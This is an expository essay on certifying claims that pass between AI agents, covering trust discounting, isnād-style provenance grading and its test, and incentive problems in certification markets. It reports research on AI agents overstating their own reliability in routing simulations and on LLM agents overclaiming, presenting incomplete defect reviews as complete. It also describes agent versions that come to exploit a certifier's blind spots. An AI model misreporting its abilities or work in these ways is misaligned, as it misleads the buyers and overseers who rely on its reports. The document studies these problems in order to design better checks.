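With a base rate of 0.70, the probability falls only from 0.78 to 0.77, but the uncertainty rises from 0.17 to 0.29. After five such messengers, the probability is 0.74 and the uncertainty is 0.63.

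With discounting, the probability never falls below 0.70, however long the chain gets. Discounting treats an untrusted messenger as uninformative, so the receiver goes back to the base rate, whereas the product treats a damaged claim as lost. Discounting is the better choice if a bad messenger only adds noise, but it gives too high a probability if agents tend to turn cautious statements into false ones, such as "the supplier is safe".

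It also treats a messenger that the receiver knows to be unreliable the same as one it has never met. In both cases the receiver's belief in the messenger is zero, so it ignores the message. One alternative turns distrust of the messenger into disbelief of the message. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) points out a serious drawback of this approach, which is that if a messenger is certain that a claim is false, the receiver becomes certain too, however little it trusts the messenger.

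*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) raises the more fundamental objection that opinions in subjective logic stand for amounts of evidence, but the discounting rule has no natural meaning in terms of evidence. As a result, the answer can depend on whether the messenger combines its evidence before sending it. Suppose the messenger has two separate sets of ten reports, with eight true in each. If it combines the sets before sending them, the purchasing agent ends up with an uncertainty of 0.23. If it sends them separately and the purchasing agent discounts each one before combining them, the uncertainty is 0.17.

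Škorić and colleagues propose discounting the evidence itself. If the purchasing agent counts each report at 85% of its value, ten reports count as 8.5 and twenty count as 17, whether they arrive together or separately. Software can then use all the evidence to compute reputations in a network of any shape, whereas the older rule often requires discarding some of it.

But the new rule also gives an odd result when a messenger claims to have checked a million reports. The messenger would be credited with 850,000, and the purchasing agent would be almost certain of the result. Under the older rule, the uncertainty could never fall below 0.15, because the doubt about the messenger applies to the whole message. The older rule makes more sense if the messenger might have made everything up, and the newer one if it might have misread individual reports.

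### Whether trust can be passed on

All these calculations assume that the purchasing agent can gain some trust in the research agent through the agents in between. Bergstra and Burgess (2006) argue in *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* that trust is not transitive, meaning that A's trust in B and B's trust in C do not always give A reason to trust C.

In this account, a promise is an agent's declaration about its own behaviour, and trust is another agent's estimate of the probability that it will keep a particular promise. Promises don't pass along a chain. If the research agent promises accurate reports to the summarising agent, and the summarising agent promises accurate summaries to the purchasing agent, the research agent has promised the purchasing agent nothing. The purchasing agent's trust in the summaries also provides no evidence about the research agent.

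Bergstra and Burgess accept a weaker inference. If A trusts B to inform it about C, and B trusts C to keep a promise to B, then A can trust C to keep that promise. This needs a different kind of trust in B, since B must be a good judge of others and honest about what it thinks. The inference also doesn't show how C would treat A.

An agent can be much better at summarising than at recommending other agents. Suppose 95 of the summarising agent's 100 checked summaries were accurate, but only 11 of the 20 agents it recommended turned out to be reliable. If the purchasing agent discounts a recommendation using the record on summaries, the belief of 0.67 falls to 0.62. If it uses the record on recommendations, which is the relevant one, the belief falls to 0.33.

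Subjective logic partly answers the objection by separating trust in an agent's recommendations from trust in its own work. In a valid chain, the last link must be trust in an agent's own work, and every earlier link must be trust in an agent's recommendations. But the values for those earlier links have to come from records of past recommendations, which many agents won't have.

Bergstra and Burgess also deny that agents must multiply trust values along a chain. The purchasing agent sees only the trust that the summarising agent reports having in the research agent, which may differ from its actual trust. An agent may choose to multiply the reported figure by its own trust in the reporter, but no law of probability requires it. This objection applies when the inputs are agents' opinions of one another, so it doesn't undermine the product rule for hops, where the 0.95 is a measured rate of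 preserving claims.

Their remedy is to avoid chains of opinion longer than one link. Everyone must then either communicate directly with everyone else or rely on a central party they all trust. A signed certificate works in much the same way. The certifier's rating reaches the purchasing agent unaltered no matter how many agents pass the claim along, so the purchasing agent has to judge the certifier but not the other agents' opinions of it.

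Trust may spread along a chain without anyone deciding that it should. *Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) describes cases in which B can add to what A relies on without A's consent or even knowledge. For example, the operator of the summarising agent might start using an outside translation agent, and the purchasing agent would then depend on a program it doesn't know about. *Living in an Impossible World* calls this involuntary transitivity corrosive because it takes away people's control over their risks, and even their knowledge of them. A receiver can protect itself by refusing any claim unless it has seen the full list of handlers.

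### Grading every transmitter: the isnād framework

Scholars of hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, adopted a similar rule centuries ago. Each report came with its isnād, the list of people who had passed it on, and scholars compiled biographical works that graded those people. In *Grading the Narrators*, the independent researcher Ali Zahid Raja adapts this method to knowledge bases that AI agents build and maintain.

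A transmitter in Raja's framework can be a source, a program that extracts text, a particular version of a model, or a person. Each one is reliable, acceptable, weak, rejected or not yet graded. Raja prefers grades to decimals because precise numbers without enough data behind them invite too much confidence. The rules are as follows:

- **Complete chains.** If any step is missing from the record, the chain counts as weak, however good the known transmitters are.
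- **Grades by subject.** A model may be reliable on historical dates and unreliable on quantum mechanics, so it has a separate grade for each field. A new version starts without grades.
- **Weakest link.** The lowest grade in the chain sets the grade of the whole. An agent that composes new text, unlike one that merely extracts or shortens, may repair an earlier fault. It can then raise the grade, but only up to its own, and only if other evidence supports the repair.
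- **Capped corroboration.** A second, independent chain can raise a claim's grade, but not above the top tier, and at least one supporting chain must meet a minimum grade. Chains that share a transmitter, a model family or an original source don't count as independent.
- **Separate criticism of content.** The system compares each claim with what the knowledge base already contains, regardless of who transmitted it.

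The chain's grade and the result of the content check together determine what the system does.

| Chain | Content consistent | Content contradicted | Content can't be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: complete, all transmitters reliable | Use | Send to a human reviewer | Use with a caveat |
| Good: complete, at least one transmitter acceptable or ungraded | Use with a caveat and seek corroboration | Hold for review | Hold for review |
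| Weak: a weak transmitter or a gap | Hold until another chain corroborates it | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| Fabricated: a rejected transmitter | Reject, and quarantine the transmitter | Reject, and quarantine the transmitter | Reject, and quarantine the transmitter |

The three columns resemble a certifier's verdicts of supported, contradicted and unverifiable, so a certificate could replace the content check. Suppose the supplier claim has a complete chain, but the summarising agent switched to a new model last week. The chain is then rated only "good". If the certifier supports the claim, the purchasing agent can use it with a caveat, and if the certifier can't check it, the claim waits for review.

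Two claims can contradict each other and both be correct in their own context. In an earlier trial on physics textbooks, this was true of all 19 contradictions that a prototype found. For example, momentum is mass times velocity for a slow-moving object, but a photon has momentum without having mass. This is a good reason to send contradictions in sound chains to a person.

The framework shares the main fault of taking the minimum, which is that a chain of twenty reliable transmitters gets the same grade as a chain of two. If "reliable" means preserving 99% of claims, and failures are independent, the longer chain preserves 82% of claims and the shorter one 98%. Raja acknowledges a special case of this, in which a claim passes twice through the same lossy step, and notes that the current software records the repetition but doesn't penalise it. Limiting the number of hops would partly solve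 the problem, as would multiplying the transmitters' success rates wherever their error rates have been measured.

### The test on textbook claims

Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims that a language model extracted from two sets of undergraduate physics textbooks. The transmitters were imaginary. Software assigned each claim to one of two text extractors and one of two models that added claims to the knowledge base. It then corrupted some claims by fixed rules, such as swapping digits, flipping signs or dropping the word "not", and marked about 5% of chains as incomplete. Only the planted corruptions counted as errors, so the test doesn't measure mistakes in the textbooks or how real agents distort claims.

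The system used 30% of the claims to calculate grades and the remaining 14,001 for the evaluation. With five subjects and ten runs, each transmitter could receive up to 50 grades.

| Transmitter | Planted fault rate | Grades earned |
|---|---|---|
| Newer text extractor | 1% | Reliable in all 50 |
| Better model | 2% | Acceptable in all 50 |
| Worse model | 15% | Rejected in 49, weak in 1 |
| Older text extractor | 18% | None |

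The system therefore identified three of the four correctly but missed the worst. According to Raja, the older extractor handled too few of the claims used for grading to receive a grade. Separate grades for each subject make missing grades more likely because they divide the evidence into smaller groups. The framework treats an ungraded transmitter like an acceptable one, so the least reliable transmitter in the test ranked above any that the system had identified as weak. Raja recommends monitoring how much evidence supports each grade and treating a persistent shortage as a risk.

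The system quarantined all 4,057 claims whose chains contained a rejected transmitter, 29% of the evaluation set. This shows that the software applied its rule correctly and could name the transmitter responsible, but not that the rule is a good one. At the planted fault rates, about 70% or more of the quarantined claims would have been undamaged. Losing that much good information might be acceptable to a buyer of brake parts, but less so to a buyer of paper clips.

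The system released no corrupted claims, but it released very few claims overall. In the main comparison, it never released more than 4.8% of claims, even when reviewers could examine half of them. This was because the content check, which compared words and looked for negations, was inconclusive on most ordinary prose, so claims with merely good chains had to wait for review. The simulation also used a reviewer that never made mistakes, unlike real reviewers.

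Raja had planned to compare the isnād system's error rate with that of a simpler system that released claims according to a confidence score. The simpler system could release any share of claims from 20% to 90%, and about 15% to 16% of those it released were corrupted. The isnād system never released close to 20% of claims, so no fair comparison was possible. The confidence scores also couldn't help identify corrupted claims, by design, because software computed them from the text before planting the faults. The result therefore doesn't show whether a real model's confidence would have helped.

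In separate trials with other settings, the system released up to 10% of claims but recovered at most one of the four grades. Stricter settings recovered two grades and released 7% to 9% of claims. Auditing more claims reduced the share released from 10% to 5.9%, because the rules for changing grades downgraded even reliable transmitters as small numbers of errors accumulated.

The textbooks overlapped too little to test corroboration in the same experiment, so Raja tested it separately. The software looked for sentences with similar meanings in two independent sources and raised the grade of a chain that it had artificially marked as weak. It did so for all 603 pairs from the ordinary and Simple English editions of Wikipedia and all 104 pairs from two physics textbooks. It correctly refused an upgrade in eight control cases, such as chains that shared a model family, but these cases used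 only the Wikipedia material.

When Raja inspected a sample of the Wikipedia matches by hand, only 65% were clearly two sources stating the same fact. Similar wording can hide an important difference, as when two sentences describe inspections of different plants. Before the system raises a claim's grade because of a second chain, it should therefore run the two-way entailment test on the pair, or compare the plant number, date and result directly.

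## How payment and selection distort ratings

A certifier needs income, and producers usually decide whether to seek a rating and which ratings to show. Both facts affect how reliable a certificate is, even if the certifier's methods are good.

### Why a market for certificates arises

Suppose a true report is worth $100 to a buyer and a false one is worth nothing. Careful research agents spend $60 on each report and get 90% right. Careless ones spend $15 and get 20% right. A buyer who could tell them apart would pay up to $90 for a careful agent's report, which is more than it cost to produce. But if half the agents are careful and the buyer can't tell which, a report is worth $55 on average. At that price the careful agents lose $5 a report, so they leave, and the remaining reports are worth $20 each.

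The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970 using the market for used cars, where bad cars are called lemons. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* applies it to AI agents. If advertising costs nothing and nobody checks it, a careless agent can copy a careful agent's advertisement, so buyers learn nothing from either. Agents that stay in the market also have no reason to spend money on reliability, because buyers pay them the same either way.

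In the paper's simulation, reliable agents are right 92% of the time and the others 55%. Half the agents start out paying to be reliable, and nearly all of them stop within a few rounds. Certificates can prevent this if faking reliability costs an unreliable agent more than it gains. When faking costs 1.5 times the gain, 58% of agents keep paying to be reliable. The parameters are all assumed, so the simulation illustrates the argument for certificates but doesn't test it. That argument is also weaker when a buyer deals with the same few agents for months and can remember who was right.

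### Choosing agents by what they claim about themselves

Instead of using a certifier, a buyer could ask each agent how reliable it is. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) describes a simulation of ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, so their claims were the highest. A program then assigned 100 tasks under each of three rules.

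| Rule for choosing an agent | Average quality of the work |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 |
| Highest self-reported quality | 0.55 |
| Highest true quality | 0.95 |

Prakash calls the second result the provenance paradox, because information about quality led to worse choices than no information. The program always picked an agent that exaggerated, no matter how many good agents were available, while random choice sometimes found a good one. Prakash's earlier paper, *LDP* (2026), used the same name for a related finding. When agents combined one another's answers, accurate information about where the answers came from didn't significantly improve the result, and noisy information made it worse.

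The paradox doesn't always occur. Prakash varied the number of agents, the share that exaggerated and the size of the exaggeration. Self-reports did worse than random choice in only 10 of the 36 combinations, mostly those where at least 30% of agents exaggerated by a moderate or large amount.

A small test with real models gave weaker results. It compared Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku limited to one or two sentences, whose self-reported quality was the highest. Over ten tasks, choosing by self-reported quality scored 8.90 out of 10. Choosing at random and choosing the best model both scored 9.30, so knowing the true quality brought no benefit over chance. Sonnet was both the judge and one of the models tested.

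In both tests, the third rule used the agents' true quality, which is equivalent to a certifier that never makes mistakes. The experiments are therefore better evidence against self-reports than for certificates.

### When the producer pays the certifier

Producers are the obvious customers for certificates because a certificate helps them sell. But a certifier that depends on their fees has a reason to be lenient. Suppose the certifier in the running example charges for each certificate it issues. It certifies 660 of 1,000 reports, and 30 of those 660 are false. If it relaxes its checks and its false acceptance rate doubles to 20%, it issues 690 certificates and earns 4.5% more. But buyers of brake parts who act on every certificate go from a combined gain of $60,000 to a combined loss of $1.14 million.

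Charging for every examination, whatever the verdict, removes that immediate reward. A producer that keeps failing can still take its business to someone else.

The strongest evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants that could cause heavy pollution had to hire and pay a private auditor, who took readings three times a year and reported them to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated some of the auditors' readings. These are the results for soot and dust from boilers at plants that stayed under the old system:

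| Reading | Auditors | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors probably invented some readings without visiting the chimney. The rules already let the regulator revoke dishonest auditors' licences and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but they didn't prevent the false readings.

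For a random half of the plants, the experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some misreporting remained, with 39% of auditors' soot and dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the independent checks.

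Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began receiving pay for accuracy, which suggests the pay helped, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new system. They also expect the changes to depend on one another. Higher pay without checks would still allow bribes, and checks without random assignment would still let plants hire the most lenient auditor.

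Much of this applies to AI agents. The company that runs a language model, rather than the model itself, profits from certification fees, and it also chooses the model, the instructions and the standard for a pass. Random assignment should be easier than it was in Gujarat, because software can immediately pick a certifier for each claim. ERC-8004 would have to change, because it lets the agent being examined name its own validator. A marketplace could pay certifiers from a pool funded by a small charge on every producer.

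Automated certifiers may also skip work, though not necessarily for money. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had six models review sets of files with planted defects. Models that worked alone reported 49.9% of the defects, and those that had to share the work with other agents reported 69.6%. Incomplete reviews were still misleading in both cases. A pool should therefore check what a certifier read as well as its verdict.

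Better incentives won't correct every error. The Gujarat auditors already knew how to measure pollution, but a certifier that misreads foreign registers needs a better model or better evidence, regardless of who pays it.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies earn most of their fees from the companies and banks whose bonds they rate. Before the financial crisis, they gave their highest grade, AAA, to many securities built from home loans. The official US inquiry into the crisis reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

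This alone doesn't prove leniency, because the agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to isolating the effect of commercial interests. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, securities that repackage other debts. The team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

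The second study suggests that relying agents should pay for certificates themselves. But the first buyer can pass a copy to everyone else for free, so few would pay. This is a good reason to collect the money through a common pool.

Mortgage securities also took years to fail, while a claim about a delivery or a software test may prove true or false within days. Leniency in certifying such claims should be easier to detect if someone records the outcomes. Claims about plant safety are closer to the mortgage case, since an unsafe plant can operate for years without an accident.

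### Showing the best of several ratings

A producer can mislead buyers even when every certifier is honest. Suppose a research agent is right 80% of the time, and certifiers estimate this from small samples of its work. Each certifier is equally likely to estimate 70%, 80% or 90%, so the estimates are right on average. The agent buys several ratings and shows buyers only the highest.

| Ratings bought | Chance of showing 0.90 | Average rating shown |
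|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.87 |

With three ratings, the probability that all three are below 0.90 is (2/3)³, or about 30%. Otherwise, at least one is 0.90. The agent now looks better on average than a rival that is right 85% of the time and buys a single rating.

An agent that shows only its highest rating gains more when the certifiers are less accurate. If three certifiers' estimates were independent and equally likely to be 0.60, 0.80 or 1.00, the average rating shown would be 0.93. If the three always agreed, the agent would gain nothing. Independence between certifiers makes their combined ratings more informative, but it also gives the agent more to gain by hiding some of them.

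A buyer could correct for an agent showing only the best of three ratings if it knew the agent had bought three, but it sees only one. If it assumes that every agent shops around, it will underrate an agent that bought one rating and showed it, so honest agents will have to shop around too. With pass-or-fail verdicts, trying three independent certifiers has the same effect as submitting a claim three times to one certifier that judges each submission independently.

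There is some evidence from credit markets that sellers hide their worse ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz reported in 2009 that structured securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later. Hidden ratings could explain this, although weak securities might have had fewer ratings for other reasons.

Compulsory disclosure of refusals would help. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) explains why sellers don't reveal bad results on their own. When some sellers have no rating, a seller with a bad one can stay silent and pass for unrated. If buyers know that every seller has a rating, the best sellers show theirs, then the next best show theirs to avoid looking worse, and so on until buyers take silence to mean the worst rating.

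Suppose 70% of 1,000 reports are true, and producers submit 600 of them, chosen at random, to the usual certifier. The buyer sees this:

| Reports | Number | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 396 | 95.5% |
| No certificate, refusals hidden | 604 | 53% |
| Refused, if the buyer can see it | 204 | 21% |
| Never submitted, if the buyer can see it | 400 | 70% |

Hiding refusals helps the producers of the 204 refused reports and harms the producers of the other 400. To prevent this, certifiers could enter each request in a shared register before they give a verdict, then publish the verdict there, favorable or not. The register should list "unverifiable" separately from "refused".

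Paying raters before they give their rating also helps. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with rating agencies that required upfront payment for their ratings. An agency that gets its fee whatever grade it gives has less reason to offer a good one to win the job.

### Unreliable producers may want certificates most

A producer with something to hide may gain much more from a certificate than one that buyers already trust. If producers with something to hide apply more often, certified claims can be less reliable than uncertified ones, a result economists call adverse selection.

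Let a be the share of true reports that producers submit, and b the share of false ones. A certificate then multiplies the odds that a report is true by

(a × t) / (b × f).

Suppose a lax certifier approves 95% of true reports and 80% of false ones, and producers are 1.5 times as likely to submit a false report as a true one. Certification then multiplies the odds that a report is true by 0.95/(1.5 × 0.80), or 0.79. If 70% of all reports are true, only 65% of certified ones are. Strict checks are a defence against this adverse selection. With the usual certifier, whose likelihood ratio is 9, producers would have to be nine times as likely to submit a false report as a true one before its certificates became worthless.

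Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found the problem among websites. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, charged sites up to $7,999 a year for a seal and relied mainly on their own statements. BBBOnLine ran a stricter scheme. Edelman compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to sites with single-use email addresses to count junk mail, and installed the sites' programs on test computers to look for spyware.

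| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | About 528,000 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's sites still did worse when Edelman controlled for popularity and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads. The BBBOnLine result is less certain because it depends on only three bad sites, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

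Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's seal didn't cover. TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's criticism, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still certify a group of sites that is worse than average if enough bad sites apply.

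The Federal Trade Commission (2015), the US consumer-protection agency, later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

Edelman suggests that sites may still pay for a worthless seal because some users learn slowly and judge it by the sites that had it years ago. Of the 28 sites TRUSTe had certified as of January 1998, none was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified as of January 2006.

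AI agents could also be slow to learn which certifiers are reliable. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents chose between two other agents 50 times in a row. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse of the two. If they choose certifiers the same way, a certifier could keep being chosen for a long time because of its early reputation. Ordinary software that tracks how often each certifier's approved claims prove false would avoid this.

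Website owners probably knew whether they sent spam, but a research agent may not know which of its reports are false, so selection among its individual claims should be weak. Selection would be stronger among operators, who know how much they spend on checking.

The certifier can avoid selection by examining a random sample of all reports in a marketplace, whether or not the producers ask, which makes a and b equal. Gujarat tried something similar by making audits compulsory, but about three in ten plants in the experiment still failed to submit a report each year. BBBOnLine's stricter checks were slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals and later closed the scheme to new applicants.

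### How much a monopoly certifier reveals

A certifier without competitors can make more money by revealing less. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that under certain conditions such a certifier's best policy is to reveal only whether quality is above some minimum. The certifier can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose sellers know what their goods are worth, and the values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. Buyers know only this range. If the certifier charges $25 to reveal a good's exact value, sellers whose goods are worth more than $50 pay for a certificate. The other goods sell for $25, their average value. A seller with a $50 good is indifferent because it keeps $25 either way. Half the sellers pay, so the certifier averages $12.50 per seller, the most it can earn by revealing exact values.

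Now suppose the certifier certifies everyone who pays and reveals nothing else, so buyers learn nothing from a certificate. If buyers assume that a good without a certificate is worthless, every seller needs one. Certified goods sell for their average value of $50, and the certifier can charge sellers almost that much. It earns about four times as much.

This result holds only if sellers know their own quality and buyers assume the worst of anyone without a certificate. Neither condition is certain among AI agents, whose operators may not know how reliable the agents are. *Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, describes a related practice in product testing, where Underwriters Laboratory and similar certifiers typically keep exact test results confidential and publish only a pass.

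A simple grade isn't always a sign of market power. Asseyer and Weksler show that less precise certificates can give the market more information overall, because the certifier charges less for them and more sellers buy them. The US Energy Star label for efficient appliances has very few grades and covers 96% of the dishwasher market, while only about half of US municipal bonds have a credit rating, on scales with around 20 steps.

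Hiding information can reduce bribery. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that producers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. But if quality depends on effort, such a certifier also gives them no reason to improve.

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But competition also gives producers more certifiers to shop among, so it needs to be combined with random assignment of certifiers or a register of refusals. A marketplace could also require every certificate to state the certifier's error rates, as the sample certificate does, so that buyers can recognise a certifier that approves everybody.

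### Learning what an automated certifier accepts

Producers can come to exploit a certifier's weaknesses without intending to deceive anyone. For example, an operator might try two versions of its research agent and keep the one that earns more certificates, without realizing that the certifier misses more of that version's errors.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that are true | 80% | 70% |
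| True reports certified | 90% | 95% |
| False reports certified | 10% | 40% |
| All reports certified | 74% | 78.5% |
| Certified reports that are true | 97% | 85% |

An operator might compare two versions of an agent, A and B. Version B is wrong more often than A, but it presents its reports in a way that convinces the certifier. The operator keeps B because it earns more certificates. Repeated over many versions, this favours agents that look reliable even if they make more errors.

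The auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its pollution controls only for that day. The follow-up checks came unannounced. A certifier can likewise vary what it examines without warning and add checks that no producer has seen. It can also base its verdict on the inspectorate's register instead of the report's wording, because better writing doesn't change the register. And it can compare approved claims with later outcomes, which would show that B's certificates fail more often than A's.

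### Paying for later accuracy

The pool could also tie certifiers' pay to those outcomes. The Brier score is suitable because it rewards honest ratings, but the payment still has to be large enough to outweigh what a producer might offer.

Suppose a certifier thinks a claim has a probability of 0.80, and the producer would pay an extra $1 for a rating of 0.95. Exaggerating worsens the certifier's expected Brier score by (0.95 − 0.80)², or 0.0225. If the pool deducts $100 times the score from the fee, the exaggeration costs the certifier $2.25 on average when someone checks the claim. But if the pool checks only 20% of claims, as in Gujarat, the expected cost is 45 cents, and the certifier still gains by exaggerating. To deter this, the pool would have to check more than 44% of claims or raise the $100 to more than $222.

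Paying certifiers for accuracy can also lead them to avoid difficult claims. They would have a reason to guess if a verdict of "unverifiable" earned nothing, and a reason to skip the search for evidence if it earned as much as a correct verdict. A flat fee for every examination plus a bonus for accuracy reduces both problems, provided that someone checks a few of the "unverifiable" verdicts to see whether the evidence was available.

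## Who checks the certifier

The purchasing agent can't check for itself that the certifier's false acceptance rate is 10%. It could ask a higher body to vouch for the certifier, but then it would need a reason to trust that body, and the problem can repeat forever, which philosophers call a regress.

Each higher level of checking helps, but less than the one before. Suppose half of all certifiers are like the one in the running example, and the other half are careless and approve 50% of false reports. Both kinds approve 90% of true reports, each certifier receives the same number of reports, and 70% of these are true. Of all the reports they certify, 87.5% are true. If a higher body recognises 90% of the careful certifiers and 10% of the careless ones, 93.8% of the reports certified by recognised certifiers are true. A third body that checks the second can add at most 1.7 percentage points,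 because only 95.5% of the reports certified by careful certifiers are true.

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophical paper on using AI against misinformation, describes the regress as a circle. To know that a statement is false, the designers must know that the process that flagged it is reliable, but to know that, they must know that the statements it flags are false. They can break the circle only if they have an independent way to check one or the other. For the supplier claim, an engineer could check the statement by visiting the plant.

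The ways of checking a certifier differ in what they leave the buyer to trust.

| Method | What it examines | What the buyer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | The certifier's competence and procedures | The assessors, and that everyday work resembles what they saw |
| Audit against outcomes | Past verdicts | The auditor's error rates |
| Public log | Which certificates exist | That somebody reads the log |
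| Recomputation | The step from data to verdict | The data, and that somebody repeats the step |
| Deposit or bounty | Whether anyone can prove an error | Whoever judges the proof |
| Legal liability | Whether the certifier took proper care | The courts, and the certifier's ability to pay |

### Accreditation

Accreditation bodies already assess the certifiers of physical goods. In the standards published by the international organisations ISO and IEC, ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services, and ISO/IEC 17011 covers the accreditation bodies that assess both.

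A laboratory has to show that its methods work, estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, and compare its results with other laboratories' where it can. A product certifier has to control conflicts of interest, and whoever evaluates a product can't also decide whether to certify it. Assessors from an accreditation body read the certifier's documents, visit its offices and watch its staff at work, then return at intervals. The chain of checks ends with the accreditation bodies, which evaluate one another under international agreements.

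Accreditation applies to a stated scope, so an AI certifier might be accredited to compare inspection reports with registers but not to judge company accounts. Assessors could test it with reports they already know to be true or false, much as laboratories receive identical samples to analyse. They would have to repeat the test whenever the certifier changed its language model, which could happen far more often than assessors normally visit.

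Accreditation shows that a certifier can do the work, but it doesn't confirm any particular verdict. The certifier in the example gets one verdict in ten wrong, yet assessors who watched it examine ten reports would have a 35% chance of seeing no mistakes. A certifier may also work more carefully while assessors are present.

Outside audits can also miss serious weaknesses. An independent auditor examined DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued web certificates, every year against a European standard for such companies, according to *Operation Black Tulip* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In 2011 an intruder still broke in and issued false certificates.

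### Auditing verdicts against what happened

An auditor can instead check how many of the claims the certifier approved were true. Suppose the certifier has approved 20,000 claims, of which 4.5% are false, as in the running example. Suppose too that the auditor catches 80% of the false claims but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| Certified claims | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
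| True | 19,100 | 955 | 18,145 |
| False | 900 | 720 | 180 |
| All | 20,000 | 1,675 | 18,325 |

The auditor flags 8.4% of the claims, nearly twice the share that are false. Although it is fairly accurate, 57% of its flags are wrong because true claims outnumber false ones by 21 to 1. A certifier that revoked the certificate for every claim the auditor flagged would raise the share of its certificates that are sound to 99%, but it would also withdraw 955 sound ones.

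The auditor can still recover the true rate by putting its catch rate and its false-alarm rate into Rogan and Gladen's correction:

(0.08375 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.045.

This gives the share of certificates that are false without showing which ones they are.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The same flags would mean that 5.8% of certificates are false if that rate were 4% instead of 5%, and only 3.2% if it were 6%. The buyer of brake parts can accept up to 4.8%, so an error of one point in the auditor's estimate of its false-alarm rate could reverse the buyer's decision. To estimate the rate to within one point, the auditor would need to test itself on about 1,800 claims known to be true. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues give implies that this auditor should test itself on about 12 true claims for every false one, because its false-alarm rate contributes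 most of the uncertainty.

Comparing certifiers is even riskier. Suppose the auditor catches 80% of certifier X's errors but only 40% of certifier Y's, perhaps because Y uses the same language model as the auditor. Suppose also that 4.5% of X's certificates and 6% of Y's are false. If the auditor assumes it catches 80% of both certifiers' errors, it estimates 4.5% for X and 2.8% for Y, and recommends Y even though X is more reliable.

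Fiedler simulated this kind of mistake with language models that judge other models' answers. The judge had a t − f of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, but the correction used the same error rates for both. The corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately on each model before sharing them between models. An auditor would similarly need a sample of claims from each certifier that are already known to be true or false.

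The regress stops at these known claims, because someone has to establish their truth directly. For plant safety, accidents alone would reveal too few of the false certificates. If 5% of the unsafe plants had an accident in the first year, an auditor who relied on accidents would find only 45 of the 900 false certificates and might estimate the error rate at 0.2%.

### When the truth never becomes known

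Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* discusses tools that help people work out what is true, and how to evaluate such tools. Forecasts are relatively easy to check because events eventually settle them. Forethought suggests testing forecasting methods on language models trained only on text from before a certain date, so that researchers can ask about later events whose outcomes are already known. Very long-range forecasts also have definite answers, but these come too late to use in testing. It is unclear what a correct rating would be for some other claims, such as that one explanation clarifies a concept better than another.

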